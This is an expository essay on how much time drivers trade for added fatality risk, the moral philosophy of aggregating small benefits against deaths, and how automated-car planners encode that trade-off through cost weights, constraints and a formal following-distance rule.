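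When the speed limit went up by 10 mph, mean speed rose by only about 2.5 mph, or 4%, but fatality rates rose by roughly 35%. If fatality rates increased with the fourth power of mean speed, they would have risen by 17%; matching the observed rise takes a power between 7 and 8. Drivers in the states that raised the limit saved about 125,000 hours of travel time, or some fourteen years, for each extra death. Valued at the average wage, that time is worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, and Ashenfelter and Greenstone put the sampling error at perhaps a third of that.

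The driver in the motorway example saves far more time per expected death, about 735,000 hours. This is partly because deaths rose more steeply on the American roads. Those roads were also more dangerous in the years before the change, with one death per 1.2 million hours of travel, compared with one per 4.5 million hours at 110 km/h in the example.

The $1.54 million is an upper bound, for the same reason as the 11 million euros. A state should raise its speed limit only if the time saved per death is worth more than a statistical life, so the states that raised theirs valued a life at $1.54 million or less. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also tried to estimate the value itself, and their estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

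Estimates for single states are even less precise, ranging from minus $1.1 million in Arkansas to $9.7 million in Wisconsin, and chance alone could explain the spread. The weighted average over all 21 states is $1.14 million, but the three states with statistically significant results average $2.31 million. Publishing only the significant results would therefore have roughly doubled the estimated value of a life.

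The estimate also may not reflect the value drivers place on a life, because legislatures, not drivers, chose the 65 mph limit. The calculation assumes that a legislature votes as a typical, informed driver would. Ashenfelter and Greenstone defend this assumption by noting that a 1984 report on the effects of higher limits was widely circulated and that no state later went back to 55. But a state might keep a popular limit without anyone having weighed the hours saved against the deaths, much as a driver keeps a habitual speed.

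### The harm to other people

A driver who speeds up also endangers people in other cars and pollutes the air for people who live near the road. Economists call such harm to others an external cost. The deaths in the motorway example include everyone killed. Suppose a quarter of the added deaths are of people outside the car and the driver ignores them. Driving at 130 is then consistent with the driver valuing their own life at nearly 15 million euros, although the gain from driving faster is still only 11 million euros per life lost.

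In his study of California, Oregon and Washington, van Benthem separated the costs that drivers bear from those they impose on others. He compared roads where the speed limit rose with similar roads in the same state where it did not. Raising the limit by 10 mph increased actual speeds by 3 to 4 mph and fatal crashes by 34% to 60%. Carbon monoxide concentrations near the affected freeways rose by 14% to 24%. In California, where he had birth records, the rate of fetal deaths late in pregnancy rose by about 9%, though this estimate depends on the distance from the road he chose as a cutoff.

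To divide crash costs, van Benthem assigned deaths in single-car crashes, including passengers' deaths, to the driver's side. He treated pedestrians' deaths as entirely external and split deaths in multi-car collisions equally among the drivers. For someone who counts only the costs on the driver's side, going faster is worthwhile if a statistical life is valued at $6.0 million or less in 2006 dollars, which many drivers could reasonably accept. For society as a whole, the higher limit is worthwhile only if a life is valued at less than $2.0 million, or less than $0.9 million if the effects of pollution on adults' health are included.

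Most of the gap comes from costs that the earlier study left out. When van Benthem counted fatal crashes alone, his ceiling for society was $5.1 million, similar to Ashenfelter and Greenstone's separate estimates for California and Oregon. Non-fatal injuries, fuel, climate damage and pollution account for the rest of the fall. The pollution figures are the least certain, because he had few monitoring stations near the roads and took the effects on adults from other research. Cars have also become cleaner, so he expects a smaller gap today for a rise from 55 to 65 mph, but still a substantial one at higher speeds.

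His results are also sensitive to the value of time, which he set at the average wage after tax. When he instead followed official guidelines and valued time on personal trips at 60% of the wage, the driver's break-even value fell from $6.0 million to $2.4 million. Society's fell almost to zero, because the injuries, fuel and pollution alone nearly cancelled out the value of the time saved.

Drivers may already pay for some of the harm through fuel tax, since a faster car burns more fuel. Tscharaktschiew (2020), in *Why are highway speed limits really justified?*, calculates that in Germany the extra tax outweighs the harm to others at mean speeds up to around 120 km/h. He expects the same in many other European countries but not in North America, where fuel taxes are much lower. The tax is enough only if drivers also judge their own gains correctly. If they overestimate the time that speed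 saves, speed limits remain justified unless something else can correct the mistake.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year. Adjusted for inflation, Ashenfelter and Greenstone's ceiling is roughly $3 million, van Benthem's figure for drivers is a little under $10 million, and his range for society is $1.4 million to $3 million. All are below the official value, so a department that applied that value to the 1987 decision would have kept the limit at 55 mph.

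This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the official value rises with real incomes as well as prices, and drivers' time has become more valuable too. Van Benthem compared his $6.0 million for drivers with the Environmental Protection Agency's official value at the time, $7.4 million, which is fairly close. The 11 million euros in the motorway example is also comparable to the official figure, but the table shows that a different assumption could easily have made the driver seem reckless.

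### Why drivers may not mean the price they pay

All these calculations use the actual time saved and an estimate of the actual risk, but drivers act on what they believe, and they tend to misjudge the time saved. Over 10 km, going from 30 to 40 km/h cuts the trip from 20 minutes to 15. Going from 70 to 110 km/h saves only 3.1 minutes, although the increase in speed is four times as large. In Svenson's (2008) *Decisions among time saving options*, people choosing between two road improvements of this kind tended to pick the one that saved less time.

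People underestimate the time they gain by speeding up from a low speed and overestimate it at a high speed, which the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson calls the time-saving bias. He thinks they judge the saving by the percentage increase in speed, so going from 70 to 110 (a 57% rise) seems to save more time than going from 30 to 40 (33%). This rule gives the right answer when both options start from the same speed, which may be why people keep using it, according to an account of his work in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

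Svenson and another psychologist, Eyal Peer, had studied the bias by asking people questions, so it might have disappeared once people were driving and could feel time pass. Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, tested this in a driving simulator. Participants drove a distance at a set speed, then drove it again at whatever speed they thought would save exactly three minutes. The bias still affected the speeds they chose.

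Overestimating the time saved by driving faster can make a driver go faster or slower than they otherwise would. Someone without a deadline who overestimates how much time 130 km/h will save has more reason to speed up. Someone who is already driving fast and needs to make up three minutes will speed up too little, because a small increase seems enough.

The bias has a modest effect in the motorway example. Going from 110 to 130 is an 18% increase, and a driver who expects the trip to be 18% shorter expects to save 5 minutes instead of 4.2. This raises the break-even value from 11 million to 13 million euros. A driver who values a life at 12 million would choose 130, and an observer who used the true saving would wrongly conclude that the driver valued it at 11 million or less. A program that infers values from driving would make the same mistake. This error is still smaller than the one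 that using the wrong power could cause.

Beliefs about risk could matter more. Most drivers consider themselves more skilful than average. A driver who believes their own risk is half the average will also halve their estimate of the added risk of driving at 130, which doubles the break-even value to 22 million euros. Drunk and reckless drivers cause a disproportionate share of deaths, so a sober and careful driver may well be safer than average. But skill offers less protection against other people's mistakes, and it does not reduce the force of an impact at 130.

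In Fuller's film experiment, people put the chance of a crash near zero until the speed was high. If drivers on a motorway judge risk the same way, they do not think they are accepting any risk to save time, and they would not slow down however high the value of a statistical life.

Drivers may value something else about speed more than the time it saves. Some drive at 130 km/h because they enjoy it or to keep up with the cars around them. If the pleasure of driving faster over those 50 km is worth one euro to the driver, the break-even value nearly doubles, to 21.5 million euros. Van Benthem left this pleasure out of his analysis, and a recording of a car's speed would not show it.

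## Whether a machine should copy the human trade-off

If an observer corrected for every mistake that drivers make about time and risk and found that they value a statistical life at 8 million euros, engineers would still have to decide whether to build that value into a car. Drivers may be wrong to accept the risks they do, especially risks to other people. Even if they are right, a company that puts a million cars on the road may owe the public more care than one driver does.

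### Deaths for the sake of convenience

Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to cure other people's headaches, no matter how many. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that the same people accept something very similar by accepting an ordinary speed limit.

He begins with a series of comparisons. One death is less bad than a very large number of mutilations, which are less bad than an even larger number of slightly smaller harms, and so on down through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each step holds, and if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, then one death is less bad than enough headaches. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to deny one of these premises, for instance by claiming that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe.

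Norcross then considers a national speed limit of 50 mph. It would almost certainly save many American lives every year, and its main drawback would be inconvenience. Yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Those who do must decide whether it is also obliged to lower the limit to 40 or 30 mph, or to ban private cars. So either many small conveniences can outweigh some deaths, or the speed limit differs from the headache case in a way that matters morally. Norcross examines eight possible differences and rejects them all.

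One proposed difference is that nobody knows who the victims of a higher speed limit will be. But a governor who bombs a city to kill its last few survivors acts just as wrongly whether or not he first learns their names. Another proposed difference is that the deaths are very likely rather than certain. Norcross replies that the headache case would hardly seem better if the victim had to play Russian roulette with only one chamber in a thousand empty. Not all the victims have agreed to the risk or gained from it either, since they include children, pedestrians and people who die from exhaust fumes without ever going near a car.

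The more promising differences are that a legislature doesn't kill anyone by raising a limit and doesn't intend anyone to die. But these differences separate the two cases only if one intended killing is worse than any number of deaths that someone foresees and allows. Norcross finds this absurd, because it would forbid shooting one man to stop a bomb that was about to destroy all life on Earth, including the man himself. The headache case is also disturbing when it involves no killing. A man is hurrying to catch a train with a headache cure for a whole town when he passes a baby drowning in a pond. Most people would say he has to stop, whatever the size of the town.

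Norcross concludes only that the headaches example need not embarrass consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. His method has a gap, because he tests the differences between that example and speed limits one at a time, though he also combines the last two. A higher speed limit imposes a tiny risk on each person, spreads it over almost everybody, and gives almost everybody something in return. Perhaps none of these features is enough on its own to distinguish the two cases, but all of them together are.

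### Justifying a risk to each person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known alternative to adding up benefits across people. According to his contractualism, an action is right only if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and Scanlon compares their objections one to one, so a million small objections never add up to a large one. In his example, a man named Jones lies trapped and in severe pain under equipment broadcasting a World Cup match. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for twenty minutes. Scanlon holds that the broadcaster must free him, no matter how many people are watching.

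This is harder to apply to roads. Suppose people could foresee how a new speed limit would affect them. Anyone it would kill would have a far stronger objection than anyone who would otherwise arrive late. The same would be true of the next lower limit, and the one below that. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, uses John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for the result, in which somebody could veto almost anything that anyone does. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, makes a related complaint about the duty to help people in need. Part of contractualism's appeal is that it seems to demand less than utilitarianism, but she argues that it would remain extremely demanding in any state of the world that people could realistically bring about.

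Scanlon wanted to allow useful but risky projects. A company may build new transmission towers, in his view, even though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, provided it takes adequate precautions. Fried doubts that this condition solves the problem. Someone has to decide when a precaution is adequate, and it is not clear how to do so without weighing its cost against the harm it would prevent, which is the kind of reasoning Scanlon set out to limit.

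The philosopher Johann Frick proposes instead to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes one of Frick's examples before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand will die. If we judge by outcomes, the children who die have the strongest complaint, which favours the first vaccine. Frick asks instead which vaccine is best for a single child. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 and the second 9.99. The same is true for every other child, so the second vaccine can be justified to each of them without adding up benefits across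 children.

A speed limit can pass this test too. Suppose that everyone on a motorway makes the 50 km trip from the earlier example a hundred times a year and that they share the risk equally. Driving at 130 km/h instead of 110 saves each of them about seven hours a year but adds roughly one chance in 100,000 of dying. If the seven hours are worth that risk to each of them, nobody has a complaint beforehand. Someone who lives beside the road and doesn't own a car does have one, because they breathe the exhaust fumes without saving any time.

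Fried objects that when everyone has the same prospects, the policy that is best for each person also has the highest total, so Frick's method gives the same answers as adding up. A contractualist can reply that the answers differ when some people bear much more of the risk than others. Fried accepts this but thinks we rarely know enough about who is at greater risk to act on it. That seems too pessimistic about traffic, where we know that a pedestrian fares worse than a driver when the two collide.

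Rüger objects that Frick's test makes the right choice depend on whether people know who will die. In the example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the woman inside, or shoot at the 25 strong ones, disfiguring the people inside so that their lives are worth 9.5 instead of 10. If everyone can see that the woman in the weak box is Zeta, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the weak box, so shooting at it gives each of them an expected value of 9.62, and shooting at the others gives 9.52. By Frick's test, the villain should then shoot at the weak box and kill whoever is inside, but Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change the answer.

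Frick's approach has a similar drawback in traffic. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that one death is better than exposing five million people each to a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would lead to about five deaths. He adds that people run risks of that size to avoid a day of headache, for example by driving to a chemist for painkillers. Together, the two premises imply that one death is better than five million headaches. A follower of Frick can reject the first premise because none of the five million has as strong a complaint as someone who is certain to die, but must then accept five expected deaths to prevent one.

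Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harm that actually occurs and the risk people live with. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends discounting a complaint only for objective risk, not for mere ignorance. On that view, the woman in the opaque box would presumably keep her full complaint, since only her location is unknown. None of these proposals has settled the matter, though Scanlon, according to Rüger, has changed his position in response to Frick's work.

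The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, unless the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers may meet this condition among themselves, because they endanger each other but all get to travel. People who don't drive have to benefit in some other way, such as from ambulances, buses or slower traffic near their homes. Hansson's condition doesn't determine exactly how much risk is acceptable for a given gain in speed, but it rules out some ways of deciding. For example, a car company could not defend a fast setting by pointing to the hours its passengers save if pedestrians bore most of the added risk.

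In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that avoiding serious injury takes priority over providing benefits, because such an injury can prevent a person from pursuing almost any aim. On this view, a regulator may require more precaution than a cost-benefit calculation would recommend. The view would also support having a machine weigh safety more heavily than people's driving implies they do.

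Compensating victims afterwards might make a risk easier to justify. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's version of contractualism has trouble explaining why anyone owes victims compensation. If the risk was fair to everyone beforehand, it is unclear what complaint the people it harmed still have.

### Trades that people make but will not name

Around 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on either a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or the hospital's other needs. People were outraged when he chose the other needs. Even when he saved the boy, they thought less of him if he took a long time to decide than if he decided at once. When the choice was between two dying boys, long deliberation made him look better. Tetlock calls exchanging a life for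 money a taboo trade-off, because people condemn even considering it.

A hospital that buys equipment could have spent the money on saving someone, and a driver who speeds up gives up some safety to save a few minutes. People tolerate such trade-offs as long as nobody describes them that way. Car companies know this from the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. The public learned of a Ford document that compared the cost of a safety improvement with the money value of the deaths it would prevent, and concluded that Ford had knowingly let customers burn to save a few dollars per car. *Negligence* (1999) calls this popular story mythical, because Ford's document dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end collisions and was not just about the Pinto. For many people, the story still sums up what is wrong with applying cost-benefit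 reasoning to safety.

If two cars drive identically, one because of a formula with a written weight and the other because its software learned from recordings of drivers, they are equally dangerous to a pedestrian. But writing down the weight does change what the company knows. Fried cites a legal scholar, Lisa Heinzerling, who argues that foreseeing deaths statistically is enough for the state of mind that murder requires. By that argument, any legislator who voted for a 65 mph speed limit knowing that it would kill people would be a murderer. Fried more plausibly holds that a person who foresees accidental deaths does not intend them in the sense of wanting them, whether or not anyone has counted them in advance.

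An explicit weight has two advantages, however. A company that has calculated the deaths can't plead ignorance, and the public can dispute its figure. But the outrage that Tetlock found gives companies an incentive to avoid setting an explicit weight. If a jury would punish a company for choosing a number but not for copying human habits, lawyers will prefer software that imitates human drivers, because it contains no number for anyone to find.

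### Routine driving and crash dilemmas

For years, public debate about the ethics of automated cars focused on the trolley problem rather than on how to trade speed against risk. In this thought experiment from the 1960s, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

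Cases in which a car must choose whom to hit are useful for testing principles. Always minimising total injury sounds like a reasonable rule, for example, but a car following it would aim for the motorcyclist wearing a helmet if it had to hit one of two. These cases are poor models of what driving software does, however. Most drivers never face such a choice, and the cases leave out the uncertainty of ordinary driving and the option of braking while swerving. They also assume that the car can recognise everyone and choose whom to hit but can no longer avoid a crash.

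Every driver has to decide how much room to leave a cyclist, but a program needs an exact answer, which it will apply millions of times. A Google patent from 2014 describes a car in a lane between a large lorry and a small car. It moves slightly away from the lorry, and so closer to the small car, because hitting the lorry would be worse. No crash is imminent, but over millions of kilometres people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and lorry drivers slightly fewer, and none of them would have agreed to it. People disagree about whether that is fair, so the question is partly political, and a company cannot answer it just by finding the best moral theory.

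Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan have argued that such examples bring the trolley problem back. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) summarises their argument that if the same situation occurs a million times, some crashes are unavoidable, so choosing a lane position also means choosing who will be in them. Bonnefon and his colleagues compare this to the rigid bull bars that some drivers fit to the front of their vehicles. The bars can protect the people inside and injure pedestrians, but this pattern is rarely apparent from a single crash and emerges only in casualty statistics.

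Both sides think that ordinary lane positions affect who dies, but they disagree about whether people's answers to crash dilemmas bear on how a car should drive the rest of the time. A pair of cases by the philosopher Frances Kamm, which Fried discusses at length, suggests that the answers may not carry over. In the first, a town lets its ambulances speed because this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills, which Kamm considers permissible. In the second, the town also commits in advance, perhaps by altering the vehicle, to never letting an ambulance brake for a pedestrian when braking would cost five patients their lives. Kamm considers this commitment impermissible because the pedestrian would die at a moment when everyone can see that the arrangement no longer serves the pedestrian's interest.

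An automated car's weights are a technical commitment of this kind. If Kamm is right, it is permissible for a company to set in advance how fast its cars pass parked vehicles, but not to use the same calculation to decide whether a car should brake once a child is in the road. Similarly, officials can use the official value of a statistical life to choose between crash barriers, but that value doesn't entitle anyone to kill a person by paying that amount.

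One way to write this into software is to make the penalty for a possible death rise faster than its probability. This has the same problem as Frick's view. Suppose the penalty is the square of the probability, summed over everyone at risk. One certain death then has a penalty of 1, while ten people with a 20% chance of dying each have a combined penalty of 0.4, so the car would choose two expected deaths over one. Fried would say the mistake is to treat certain harm as different in kind from risk, because every harm is uncertain until it happens, even when someone fires a gun at another person's head. She thinks the horror of watching an identifiable person die explains our reaction better than any moral principle does. But she grants that a workable policy may have to take that reaction into account, because people will refuse to stand by and follow a rule they accepted in calmer circumstances.

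### One weight for a whole fleet

Suppose a company runs a million cars on motorways, each covering 15,000 km a year. Using the illustrative figures from the earlier example, they cause about 30 deaths a year at 110 km/h. Raising their speed to 130 km/h adds 28 or 29 deaths a year and saves the passengers 21 million hours. A human driver who makes the same change over 15,000 km a year adds about a 3 in 100,000 chance of a death each year, which is too small to notice. The added risk per car is the same in both cases, so the company may not have to meet a stricter standard just because people are almost certain to die from its decision.

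The British philosopher James Lenman, whom Fried quotes, draws a similar contrast. He thinks one person may go for a drive partly because the risk is so small, but a government setting speed limits must be stricter because somebody is bound to be hurt. Fried replies that the conduct and the risk per trip are the same in both cases. If 40 mph in a city street is too fast for everybody, it is too fast for each driver, whether the danger is described as a small chance per driver or as a number of deaths per year. Her reply also applies to the fleet. A million human drivers who choose 130 km/h cause as many extra deaths as a million automated cars set to that speed, so the fleet's size alone does not justify giving more weight to safety.

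Other differences between a company and a driver do matter. A driver picks a speed in traffic, out of habit and with a poor grasp of the time saved, which partly excuses a bad choice. A company has no comparable excuse, because it has months to choose, employs people who can do the calculation, and can change the setting overnight. If it weighs risk against time wrongly, all its cars will also err in the same direction, whereas some human drivers go too fast and others too slowly.

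Hansson distinguishes between the people who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. A driver belongs to all three groups. A self-driving car company decides and earns money from faster trips, but its managers aren't on the road in its cars. This gap between deciding and being exposed is a better reason for outside scrutiny than the number of deaths. Audits are valuable here because an inspector can check the written weight that the software gives to speed against risk, or replay its choices, which nobody can do with a driver's habits.

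Companies also know more about where the danger is. Fried thought that we seldom have enough information about individuals to treat their risks differently, but a company whose fleet records every near miss outside a school has that information. It can no longer call its setting a fair gamble for everyone when it can tell from its own data which children walk between the parked cars.

All this justifies a stricter standard for how the company chooses and defends the weight it gives safety, and more caution wherever caution is easier for a machine than for a person, as with staying alert at the end of a long day. It does not show that giving safety more weight is always better. Suppose automated cars have 50% of the death rate of human drivers, and a slower setting would reduce that to 40% of the human rate. If more than one in six passengers went back to driving themselves because the slower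 cars annoyed them, total deaths would rise.

Giving every passenger's minute the same weight can also be too rigid. *Negligence* describes two speeding drivers. Amy is taking her child to hospital in what she reasonably believes is an emergency. Beatrice is rushing to a business meeting, and reasonably believes that missing it would delay a health programme and might cost several lives. Many people would probably forgive Amy more readily, even though more lives may depend on Beatrice. A car that weighted their minutes like anyone else's would slow them both down. A car that accepted claims of urgency would need rules for which claims to believe and which ones count as reasons to endanger others.

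### What people want from an automated car

If the choice of weight is partly political, it makes sense to ask the public. Krügel and Uhl did so with an online survey in Germany. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could slide it left or right in 99 steps. The closer the car was to a vehicle, the more likely they were to collide, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest overall risk of a crash. The researchers varied the number of people in the other vehicles, replaced one of the cars with a cyclist in some versions, and asked some participants to imagine sitting in the self-driving car.

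Most participants considered more than the risk of a crash. On average they placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, even when this raised the risk to themselves. The shifts were small. Each one-unit rise in the ratio of passengers increased the distance to the fuller car by about two steps out of 99. Replacing one person with five therefore moved an empty self-driving car by about nine steps, and one with the participant inside by about eight. Cyclists got a little extra room, but the difference was clear only when the car on the other side held four or five people. Vulnerability cannot explain this, because a crash was fatal for everyone. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may deserve the room because they endanger others less.

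We can compare these answers with the choices of someone who only wanted to minimise deaths. Suppose the chance of hitting a vehicle at distance *d* is proportional to e^(−*kd*), where *k* is how quickly the risk falls with distance. With *m* people in one vehicle and *n* in the other, expected deaths are lowest when the empty car moves ln(*m*/*n*)/(2*k*) away from the middle. If the car carries a passenger who would die in either crash, the ratio becomes (*m*+1)/(*n*+1). For five people against one, the passenger should therefore make the shift about a third smaller. The participants' shift was only about an eighth smaller, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish an eighth from a third. So the participants may have counted themselves as one life among the others, or hardly thought about themselves at all.

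The second possibility is a reason for caution. In earlier surveys about unavoidable crashes, Bonnefon and his colleagues found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. Krügel and Uhl think that people are more generous when they face a risk of death rather than certain death, much as someone might run into a burning building if there was a chance of getting out. That is believable, but participants in an online survey give up nothing by being generous. The evidence would be more convincing if they started with some money and lost it whenever "their" car crashed.

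The results also may not reflect the German public. Krügel and Uhl kept only the 1,807 of 4,104 participants (44%) who answered both control questions correctly. This group understood the task well. When the researchers later asked 51 of them where the risk of a crash was lowest, their average answer was almost exactly the middle. But people who pass a comprehension test may think differently from those who fail it. The effect was also weaker when the fuller car was on the right, and in several of those cases the self-driving car's average position did not differ significantly from the middle. Krügel and Uhl suspect that this comes from the German habit of keeping a lane free for emergency vehicles.

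They suggest training driving software on such judgments to build a consensus about which risks are acceptable. But averaging about 1,800 answers does not produce a consensus. A contractualist would want to know whether the people who get less room could reasonably object, and we can't learn that from the average.

In 2017, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues tested whether people want an automated car to drive as they do. Participants drove in a simulator and later rode in simulated automated cars with different styles, including their own, without being told which was which. They tended to prefer a style considerably more defensive than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they thought was theirs, but they were often mistaken, because they drove more aggressively than they realized. Their preferences also varied with the traffic situation.

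The study was small, people may be more nervous as passengers because they cannot brake, and arriving late in a simulator has no real consequences. Still, the result counts against the simplest reason for copying drivers, which is that people would get the car they want. Most participants would have found a perfect copy of their own driving too aggressive and would not have recognised it as theirs.

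## Writing the trade-off into a driving program

The people in Basu's simulator wanted a car that drove more defensively than they did, but a programmer needs to know how much more. The answer goes into the planner, the part of the driving software that decides several times a second where the car should be over the next few seconds. Engineers can write it as a penalty for risk, a limit on risk, or a combination of the two.

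### Scoring the possible paths

A planner generates many candidate paths, each a combination of steering and speed that the car could physically follow. It predicts where other road users might go, usually as a spread of likely positions. It then scores every path with a cost function, starts following the path with the lowest score, and repeats the process a moment later with new sensor data.

Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, describes a Google patent for software that decides whether a car should change lanes to get a better view of a traffic light. The software calculates risk by multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its likelihood. It weights the possible benefits by their likelihood too, then adds up the results. The car changes lanes only if the benefits exceed the harms by a reasonable margin.

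Suppose a delivery van blocks part of a lane, and a planner has three candidate paths. A path gets 1 penalty point for each second of delay, 5 for crossing the centre line and 100 million for a crash, so a crash counts as much as about three years of delay. If the chance of a crash is one in 100 million when passing slowly and seven in 100 million when passing at full speed, the scores might look like this.

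| Path | Delay | Discomfort | Crossing the line | Crash risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Slow down and pass | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Pass at full speed | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 12 |

The car slows down and passes. If an engineer halves the weight on a crash, passing at full speed has the lowest total, at 8.5 points compared with 9.5 for slowing down and passing. If the penalty for crossing the line is more than 17 points, the car waits behind the van.

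Engineers sometimes choose such weights without putting a value on a crash. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) gives a simple cost function for steering, in which one term adds up the squared distance from the desired path and the other adds up the changes in steering angle. With more weight on steering changes, the car steers more gently but drifts more from the path. An engineer can derive these weights from real costs, such as wear on the steering, or adjust them until the car handles well. Squaring the distance also affects the trade-off, because being a metre off the path adds four times as much to the total as being half a metre off.

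### Costs and constraints

In the example with the van, a long enough delay could outweigh any of the other penalties. A constraint instead rules out a path, however attractive it is otherwise. If the centre line is a constraint, the car has to stop behind the van even if the wait lasts all afternoon.

Gerdes and Thornton, Stanford engineers, compare costs to consequentialism and constraints to an ethics of duties. They want collision avoidance to be a constraint. An engineer could instead make hitting a pedestrian a million times as costly as a sharp turn of the wheel, but weights that far apart cause numerical problems, and the car may make abrupt or extreme movements. They also think this trade-off misrepresents the priorities, since smooth steering should never be weighed against a pedestrian's safety.

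When constraints conflict, no path satisfies them all. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which the car obeys whenever some path allows it. If none does, breaking the constraint adds a very high penalty. Gerdes and Thornton rank their rules by giving them different penalties. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless that is the only way to obey the first rule, and it should not hit any other object unless that is the only way to obey the first two.

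Gerdes and Thornton treat most traffic laws as costs, because human drivers do. People drive a few miles per hour over the limit, roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked car. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. In Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, a car that treats both edges of its lane as hard constraints stops behind an obstacle and stays there, blocking the traffic behind it. With soft constraints, it can use the oncoming lane where passing is allowed and the lane is clear, or else the shoulder. The researchers worry that the public would reject cars that slowed traffic by following every rule.

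The fact that drivers bend a rule is weak evidence that a company may program a million cars to bend it. Gerdes later took a stricter view. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview about his work with Ford, he says that a car should break a traffic law only when necessary to avoid a collision, and that other drivers' speeding gives it no legal basis to speed. (Tesla's cars later became the subject of a dispute on this point.) Taken literally, his later rule would leave the car waiting behind the van.

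His view of unavoidable crashes seems to have changed as well. Under the three ranked rules, a car would swerve into another vehicle to avoid a cyclist who had suddenly entered its lane. In the interview, Gerdes rejects this because the people in the other vehicle have done nothing wrong. He says the car should do everything it can to avoid the cyclist without drawing anyone else into the conflict. Goodall has a related objection to ranking pedestrians above everyone else. If a car had to avoid a pedestrian no matter what, it would swerve into the path of a full bus in a two-lane tunnel.

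A constraint against collisions also needs a numerical threshold for acceptable risk, because no path is completely free of risk. Goodall points out that a car can never establish with certainty that the oncoming lane is clear. It might calculate a 98% or 99.99% probability, and an engineer has to decide in advance how high that probability must be before the car crosses the line. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, object that planners built only from rules tend to ignore probabilities and would need a rule written in advance for every unusual situation.

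With such a threshold, a constraint becomes a limit on risk. If the limit in the van example is five in 100 million, the car may pass slowly but not at full speed. Unless risk also appears in the cost function, the program gives no preference to paths with even lower risk. The car then behaves like a satisficing driver in Sarkar and colleagues' threshold model, picking the quickest option that is safe enough. Roff mentions satisficing as an example of how an engineer's choice of mathematics can favour one kind of behaviour over another.

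### A formula for the following distance

The best-known limit for automated cars comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take some 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They therefore propose rules that can be used to prove that a car will not cause a crash.

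The rules interpret the legal duty to take reasonable care. No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it. The model guarantees only that the car will not be to blame. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

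Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car might brake at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 15.25 metres before braking and 120.1 metres while braking, and the front car takes 56.3 metres to stop. The safe gap is therefore about 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds. If the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the gap falls to 39 metres, or 1.3 seconds.

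| Response time | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 79 m (2.6 s) |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 39 m (1.3 s) |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 20 m (0.7 s) |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 135 m (4.5 s) |
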